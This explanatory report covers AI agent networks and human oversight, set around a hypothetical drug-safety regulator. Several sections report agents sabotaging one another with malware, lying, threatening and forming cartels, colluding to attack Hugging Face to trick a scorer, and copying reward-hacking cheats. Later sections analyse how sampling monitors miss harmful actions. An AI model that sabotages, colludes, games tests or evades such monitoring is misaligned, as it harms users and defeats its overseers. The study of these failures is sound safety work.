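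Agents whose piece of information points clearly to one answer mostly keep their first opinion, while the rest copy what they hear. In a group of 16, the correct answer almost always has a firm supporter and the rival answer often has none. In a group of 64, both answers have supporters who never give in, so neither can win over the whole group. In Pavlova and Tanaka's model, accuracy falls with group size only if agents with ambiguous information also lean towards one of the answers. If they copied neutrally, the average share of correct answers would keep rising as the group grew.

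GPT-4o agents therefore split in both studies, but for different reasons. Large groups in the agreement study had no evidence and could not maintain a majority, while agents in the Flag Game had too much evidence of different kinds. Pavlova and Tanaka consider a split less dangerous than agreement on a false belief, because a group that has converged has nothing left to correct itself with. That seems right when someone can act on the disagreement. For example, a drug committee that learned its agents were divided 60 to 40 would order another review, but it would have no reason to question a unanimous mistake.

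Results depended heavily on the set-up. When every agent could see every report, instructions on how to weigh other agents' reports raised accuracy from 54 to 81 percent with the same evidence. In the paired version, encouraging agents too strongly to trust others made results worse. Teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 beat teams of either model alone. As contrary messages accumulated, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned the right answer even when its own piece of the flag fitted only one country, while both GPT models kept it. Larger groups were also harder to correct. Giving one agent in eight a clear piece of the flag improved accuracy by 40 points in a group of 8 and by about 17 in a group of 128. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against treating any of these results as findings about agents in real use.

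GPT-4o agents in the Flag Game were more accurate on average after exchanging messages than when they guessed alone. A test on practical work found less benefit. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that they found about as many flaws as separate agents that worked on different sections of the code and processed the same amount of text. This is mild evidence against patchwork AGI, though it covers only one kind of task. Anderson suspects that coordination helps more when a task requires connecting findings from different places.

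### Conflict over shared resources

In the GovSim tests, which Hammond and colleagues describe, agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution, and the resource collapses if they take too much. Even the most advanced of the 15 models prevented collapse only 54 percent of the time. Reasonable reactions can lead to collapse, because when one agent begins to take more, the others also take more before the resource runs out. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found, in a different game over a limited resource, that more sophisticated agents improve or worsen the result depending on how much of the resource there is per agent, which an operator could calculate before switching them on.

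Agents can also work against each other when their instructions conflict. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents worked on the same codebase, with individually harmless instructions to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Human engineers would probably have asked their colleagues why they were undoing the work.

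Training seems to explain some of this aggression. In a simulation where agents run competing vending businesses, Claude models lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed cartels, showing both conflict and collusion. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business and in resisting hostile agents. When the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

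### Cheating that spreads

Collusion does not require advanced AI. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. More capable agents can also collude against the people who test them. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a security test exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common motive was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it.

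Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating passes between agents under controlled conditions. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to write a program and could run some tests on it, one of which was faulty, as if it required a program that adds numbers to return 5 for 2 + 2. The instructions forbade tricks such as making the program return the expected answer just for that case, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the faulty test or reported the fault.

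Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, rather than to being in a team. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

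Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for the older model GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the test.

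Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer that read the code let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always behaved honestly. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating evidently depends on the task, and Vaid tested only programming tasks with a fault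 built in.

### Agents that warn others

Honest agents could reduce cheating by speaking up early. In teams of six where one member had cheated and the record did not show whether the cheat was accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it. The number fell to 12 after one warning in the team's chat and to 2 after two warnings. A warning did much less once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82 percent still cheated. An honest agent's note in the record itself, rather than in the chat, had almost no effect.

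Vaid planted these warnings, so they show what a warning can achieve but not how often agents would give one unprompted. On that point, Vaid cites a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no means of stopping it. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent in the Hugging Face incident tried to report or stop the others. He suggests that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those most likely to object did not see them.

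### Conformity, imitation and goals

Much of this resembles human conformity. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after others in the room had given an obviously wrong answer, and many went along with it. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar task that De Marzo and colleagues gave to AI models. The models were always right when asked alone, but began to give wrong answers after reading that others had done so, and they deferred more to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots". Asch found that conformity fell greatly when just one other person gave the right answer, much as it did after one or two warnings in Vaid's teams.

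In another of the group's preprints, populations of 50 agents often settled on positions that their members would have rejected individually. A few stubborn agents could shift the rest to a new position, which held after the stubborn ones had gone. But the causes may differ from those in people. Asch's subjects faced others in person, and many feared seeming odd. The agents in the agreement study had no memory and no reputation to protect. In one of Vaid's experiments, 84 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat presented as a teammate's, but 72 of 84 copied it when told that it was their own earlier attempt, so most of the effect did not require another agent. Models learn from text in which people follow examples and respect official approval, and they may continue that pattern.

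Agreement among AI agents is, by itself, poor evidence that they share a goal. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, shows that a population can converge on an outcome that no agent prefers. One agent makes an arbitrary choice, the next treats that choice as evidence, and the effect grows as more agents do the same.

Copying alone cannot explain Vaid's results, though, because some agents cheated before they had seen anyone else do it. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and no cheating, 14 percent cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. More likely, they were trying to pass the test and learned from their teammates' failures that honest work would not succeed. A teammate's cheat then gave agents a method that worked, and the word "accepted" gave them something like permission. The agents at Hugging Face seem to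 fit this description, though the evidence comes from a six-day investigation that relied heavily on AI to read the records, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

These goals are narrower than the lasting ones in Bostrom's argument. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Anderson argues that short-lived goals can still be dangerous, because copies of a model in the same situation are likely to go wrong together. He also expects groups to drift towards more ambitious goals, since an agent that wants something difficult has more reason to recruit others. He concedes that the agents at Hugging Face, which did recruit others,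 kept to the modest aim of beating their test.

### Networks that include people

Almost all of these experiments used copies of one model, or of a few, in games that lasted minutes and had no consequences. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer to the networks in which people already work. Members of each group played a game in which they had to converge on common descriptions, and AI agents made up between none and three quarters of the group. With one agent for every seven people, consensus was 8 percent stronger than among people alone. The agents tended to adopt the people's way of describing things, though there were too few agents to be sure of that. At intermediate shares, neither side fully adapted and consensus weakened. At three quarters, consensus recovered, and the people adopted the agents' language.

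Groups with few AI agents and groups with many reached about the same level of agreement, so a manager who measured only agreement could not have told them apart. This matters for AI's role as a rival, in which people lose influence without any open dispute. The experiment concerned wording, which few people would argue about. They might resist longer over a diagnosis, at least if they had examined the patient themselves.

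The arithmetic of the Flag Game should carry over to such groups because it does not depend on whether the witnesses are machines. In any large group, someone is likely to hold misleading evidence and stick to it. The figure of 1,000 agents probably will not carry over, since no nurse will read a thousand opinions before giving one. Behavior that spreads through a shared record may carry over most easily. Suppose the hospitals in the drug-safety network can see which of one another's reports the regulator's software has accepted, and one hospital's agent discovers that reports go through faster if it leaves out the patient's other medicines. Agents at other hospitals would see both the omission and that the software accepts it. Staff who write reports by hand would see the same thing, and people also copy what colleagues get away with, but a nurse who leaves out the medicines can lose their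 job over it and may tell someone about it.

Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and that warnings reach the group before the work is accepted. The regulator could compare a sample of reports with the original patient files before its software accepted anything from that batch. If a bad report had already been accepted, marking it as rejected would probably not be enough, since many agents copied cheats that were marked as rejected. Deleting it from the shared record might work better, but nobody has tested that.

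## What people can oversee in each role

A shared record can spread a bad practice among AI agents faster than people can withdraw it, so someone with the power to stop the problem has to notice it early. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. By that standard, a person who clicks "approve" without the time or knowledge to do anything else is not overseeing the system. They warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

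The least demanding kind of oversight is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. Error detection is harder because the person has to spot bad outputs from a system that seems to be working. Synergy is harder still because the person must also leave the good outputs alone. The teams that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed did not, on average, achieve synergy.

What people have to watch, and what they can do about it, also depends on AI's role.

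| | Tool | Component | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must oversee | Each output, before anyone acts on it | The combined effect of many agents | The system's power over people, and their dependence on it |
| Who can intervene | The user | Whoever runs the network or can set rules for all its members | Courts, regulators and owners, if they can still manage without the system |
| What an intervention is | Rejecting or correcting the output | Disconnecting an agent, slowing traffic or reversing a batch of actions | Penalising the owner, or giving the work back to people |
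| How it fails | The user approves without really checking | There is too much to read, or no single action looks wrong | The law does not reach the owner, or nobody can do the work any more |
| Drug-safety example | An analyst compares a summary with the original reports | The regulator stops its duplicate checker and restores merged reports | The regulator refuses a maker's flood of queries, or sorts reports by hand |

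Intervening is harder in each successive column. An analyst can reject a summary in seconds. Stopping the duplicate checker holds up reports from every hospital, and rebuilding a team of analysts takes years. An institution that waits until it has to rebuild its team may not have the time or resources to do so.

### Checking advice before acting on it

When AI is a tool, the person who uses it also oversees it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews the research on why these users miss errors. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests.

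Expertise helps with oversight less than one might hope. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers trusted a coding agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Vaid's cheating agents wrote programs that would have satisfied those programmers. Other users take fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experts are especially prone to over-reliance just outside their specialty, for instance when a skilled programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

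Mitchell and colleagues claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. They draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, but the operator still has to take over in the rare cases the machine cannot handle, which are usually the hardest. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce more of it, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely.

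The evidence for this argument varies in strength. Automation bias and anchoring have a long research record. The evidence that supervising AI agents erodes people's skills is newer and includes many self-reports, along with an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, though Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent requests permission for a chain of actions already under way. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only studies that follow the same supervisors for several years could show whether people fail to adapt.

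Their remedies do not depend on settling this. Software can prompt reviewers to record their own view before showing them the agent's. In the drug-safety network, an analyst would read a few dozen original reports and note the worrying ones before opening the summary. Software can also group related actions, so that the reviewer judges one complete piece of work instead of forty fragments, and automatically check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether the summary accounts for all four hundred reports. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, drop targets for the number of approvals, and make sure that reviewers do not benefit from approving.

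There is early evidence that people like systems less when they have features that reduce over-reliance. A supplier competing for users therefore has a reason to leave them out, and the employer may have to insist on them.

Employers can also measure how well the checking works. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may have stopped looking. Planting known errors is a more direct method. Suppose the regulator slips 40 faulty summaries into an analyst's work over a month, and the analyst catches 28. The catch rate is 70 percent, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 55 to 82 percent. A rate that falls month after month would be a reason to change the analyst's workload.

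Planting errors has drawbacks, some of which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may use the results to punish people. Reviewers may learn to look for the planted kind of error and miss others. The regulator can plant only the errors it has thought of, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of unfamiliar ones.

### Sampling fifty thousand actions a day

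Nobody can read everything that a large network of agents does. Suppose the agents in the drug-safety network take 50,000 actions a day, and one reviewer reads 500 of them, chosen at random. That leaves less than a minute for each in an eight-hour day. Each harmful action has a 99 percent chance of escaping the sample, so if there are 10 of them, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

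With 100 harmful actions, the chance of catching at least one is about 63 percent. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful action they see. If they recognise only half, each harmful action has a 99.5 percent chance of escaping detection.

| Harmful actions a day | Caught at least one in a day, if the reviewer recognises all | Caught at least one in a day, if the reviewer recognises half | Caught at least one in 30 days, if the reviewer recognises half |
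|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | Over 99.9% |

Random sampling is therefore good for finding repeated errors but rarely stops a single one. If the hospitals' agents leave out patients' other medicines a hundred times a day, the reviewer will probably find out within a week, but if one agent deletes an archive once, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

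Adding reviewers improves the odds slowly. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of 10 harmful actions on the same day, the regulator would need 26 people to read about 13,000 actions, or 52 people if they recognise only half of the harmful actions they read. Concentrating on actions that a filter flags as risky takes fewer reviewers. Suppose the filter flags 5,000 actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. One reviewer who reads 500 of the flagged actions has a 57 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 8. But that reviewer will never see the two the filter missed, so part of the day should go to a purely random sample of all actions. Using 100 of the 500 readings for this lowers the chance of seeing a harmful action to about 49 percent, but it is the only way to find out what the filter misses.

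Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend this kind of triage, with automated rules handling reversible, low-risk actions and people reviewing those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to affect outsiders. They call it "oversight saturation" when agents outpace their reviewers, and note that this can persist unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong. Their most useful proposal is to set a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The agents' speed then depends on how fast people can check them, so the owner loses some of the speed that made them attractive.

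Sampling also relies on harmful actions looking harmful individually. When the network's duplicate checker reduced forty cases of liver damage to twenty-five, each merger joined two reports that looked alike, and a reviewer would probably have approved any one of the mergers. Reid and colleagues say that in such cases of "diffuse causation" there is no decisive step. Someone has to watch totals instead, such as the share of reports merged for each drug each week. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and distinguish it from correcting individual outputs in real time.

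When people notice a problem, telling the agents about it may not be enough. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents with their own computers and a shared chat were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file named as if it were the list, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and stopped only when a person ended the search. The agents came from different companies, so variety among models did not prevent this.

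### Names, records and brakes

Because no reviewer can follow every agent, several researchers propose controls on the network itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares these controls to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer however well each person drives. The number of these controls an organisation can install depends on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish networks that one organisation runs, networks whose members have agreed on common rules, and the open internet, where no one is in charge and Schneider's megasystem control problem arises. The drug-safety network belongs to the second group, since a regulator can make rules for hospitals and manufacturers but does not own their software.

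An agent identifier could lead to the person or company responsible without showing their name to everyone, much as the police can trace a car's owner from its number plate. Chan and colleagues want one for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can have different users and do different things. If a maker's agents sent the regulator thousands of queries under different names, identifiers would show that they all came from one company.

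AI agents have no body, so they can't prove who they are with a fingerprint or a face as people can. According to *AI Identity* (2026), standards bodies have mostly responded by treating agents like any other running program. Google's protocol for communication between agents has each agent publish a file with its name, address, skills and login requirements. Thieves can steal identifiers, and an agent without one can still do harm. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

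Certificates could show others how an agent behaves, for example whether a person reviews its actions, but a certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Agents can also keep better records than people do. The legal scholar Noam Kolt pointed out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can design agents to log everything they do, although outsiders still know little about how the leading companies build and test them. Reid and colleagues want the logs to include messages between agents too. With such a log, the regulator could trace the fifteen missing cases back through the merged reports to the hospitals' rewording, but it might still not know whom to blame, since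 every agent did something reasonable.

Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards. Each hospital could be liable for the accuracy of what its agents submit, and the regulator for every report its software merges, with a duty to keep the originals. Both would then have a reason to test how their systems work together before a case goes missing.

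Other measures limit connections and speed. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, so that a service can shut out agents while staying open to people. If a fault spread through the hospitals' agents, the regulator could close their channel, and nurses could still file reports through a web form. This works only if agents don't use the form themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that agents may soon be able to use human interfaces well enough to do so. Faster access through the agents' channel would encourage their owners to use it.

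At 50,000 actions a day, the agents take about 35 a minute, so a problem that takes people an hour to notice and stop would affect about 2,000 actions. The regulator could hold every merger and deletion for a day before making it final, and let everything else through immediately. Reid and colleagues add that switching off an agent should also switch off any helpers it has started, that agents should expire after a set time, and that the system should cap the number of agents. Any cap on messages should limit queries from manufacturers rather than reports from hospitals, because a contaminated batch of medicine would produce a sudden surge of genuine reports.

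Chan and colleagues also discuss rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. Some actions can't be undone, though. For example, the regulator can restore a merged report, but not the health of a patient who took the drug in the meantime. Easy rollbacks may also make owners careless, because others bear the consequences of their mistakes.

### Staying able to work without the system

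All these controls assume that people could manage some other way if they turned the AI off. When AI is a rival, that ability is the main thing to protect.

A fallback can do less than the system it replaces. Suppose hospitals send in 2,000 reports a day and an analyst can sort 80 by hand. Replacing the agents completely would take 25 analysts. But if a fifth of the reports concern deaths or hospital stays, five analysts could sort those 400 and keep the most urgent warnings coming. The regulator would have to decide in advance which reports come first, and test the plan by occasionally switching the agents off for a day.

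The analysts also have to stay in practice. Mitchell and colleagues want employees to regularly do their underlying work without AI, and Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people. If each analyst sorted reports by hand one day in twenty, the regulator would also have an independent check on the agents, because it could compare the analysts' rankings with the agents' rankings of the same reports.

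New staff are a harder problem because people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills to judge its output. A regulator that relies on its older analysts' experience would then lose its fallback when they retire. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that laws demanding human oversight assume people already have the necessary awareness and judgement, and that schools and professional training should develop both. Their proposal is theoretical, and they have not yet tested it. More simply, a regulator could have new analysts sort reports without AI for their first year.

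Reviewers' skills are of little use without access to the original records and the authority to act. If hospitals send only summaries drafted by their agents, the regulator has nothing to sort by hand, so it has to keep access to the patient files. Reid and colleagues say reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access and force a return to manual work, since otherwise they can approve but not intervene. The regulator also needs the legal right to ignore repetitive queries from a manufacturer's agents and to issue a warning while objections are pending.

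These arrangements are expensive even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a finance ministry will be tempted to cut them. They are easier to defend if the law requires them than if they are only an item in the regulator's own budget.

### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act contains a narrower duty of this kind, which covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those in certain regulated products or in listed areas like education and the administration of justice. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or similar means. Software that sorts reports of side effects might well fall outside this duty.

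The Act has been in force since August 2024, but nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the duty will work well for agents even then. A system's supplier has to build in oversight measures or specify them for the customer. The customer has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. But the Act doesn't clearly require the customer to carry out the measures the supplier specified, even though the customer is the one who sees what the agent does each day.

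They also question the stop button. For an automatic shutdown, someone must specify the triggers in advance, and agents face situations nobody foresaw. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to. The first objection applies less to a button that a person presses, since people can react to surprises. But they have to notice the surprise in time, which sampling and fatigue again make difficult.

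Responsibility is another weak point. One company may train the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it, and none may know enough to manage the risk alone. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that firms supplying the tools an agent uses often fall outside the Act's main categories. Enforcement also needs staff, and the EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025 for all its work, while METR, which studies a small part of the problem, had 30. The AI Office paid senior technical specialists $52,000 to $109,000, and METR paid $200,000 to $340,000.

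### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an international agreement on the same principle. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

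- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The government's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute believed, while remaining highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. It is to publish proposals for international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham hopes to conclude the agreement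 at the Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027.

The first guardrail is close to Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight, but the standards would still have to settle who should be able to step in and how quickly. Politics may be a greater obstacle. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. A compact without the United States would leave out most of the companies whose systems it concerns.

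### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Burnham's principle is that people should always stay in control. In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether some of them believe this. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report citing people familiar with internal discussions, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reported reasoning is that once AI prevents deaths better than any person can, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical, much like insisting on human drivers after self-driving cars had proved safer.

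Rivals had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that curing cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that it is very common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

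Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender free will "absurd". In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length, he compared government by AI to autocracy. Even if an autocrat made better and faster decisions, he wrote, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished giving up self-determination from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling the same kinds of products, and that Mustafa Suleyman of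 Microsoft agreed with him.

Axios stood by its report, which listed earlier remarks by Amodei. He said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 that AI systems would one day lead research and give orders to people. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to values derived from people's own. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. In its report on the denial, The Straits Times noted that his post did not address the earlier remarks.

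Amodei and his critics now say nearly the same thing about government itself. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, suggests that the two sides may be closer in practice than in their rhetoric. Both also have commercial interests, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week earlier and its critics make competing agents. It is still unclear how many separate tasks people can hand over before the result amounts to government by AI. Amodei wrote that people may want limits on AI that builds its successors, but he did not say where those limits should lie. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. His rivals face the same question about their own systems.

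The line between a task and a decision about how people should live is fairly clear for driving a car, but not in the drug-safety network. Sorting reports looks like a task, but someone has to decide how many cases of liver damage justify withdrawing a drug that helps thousands of other patients. If the agents' threshold decides this, the agents are making a political choice, even if the regulator doesn't call it one.

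Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. This could happen without anyone choosing to hand over power, so a ban on government by AI would not prevent it. A regulator could guard against it by listing the judgements its committee must make itself, such as setting that threshold, and having members explain each one from the original reports.
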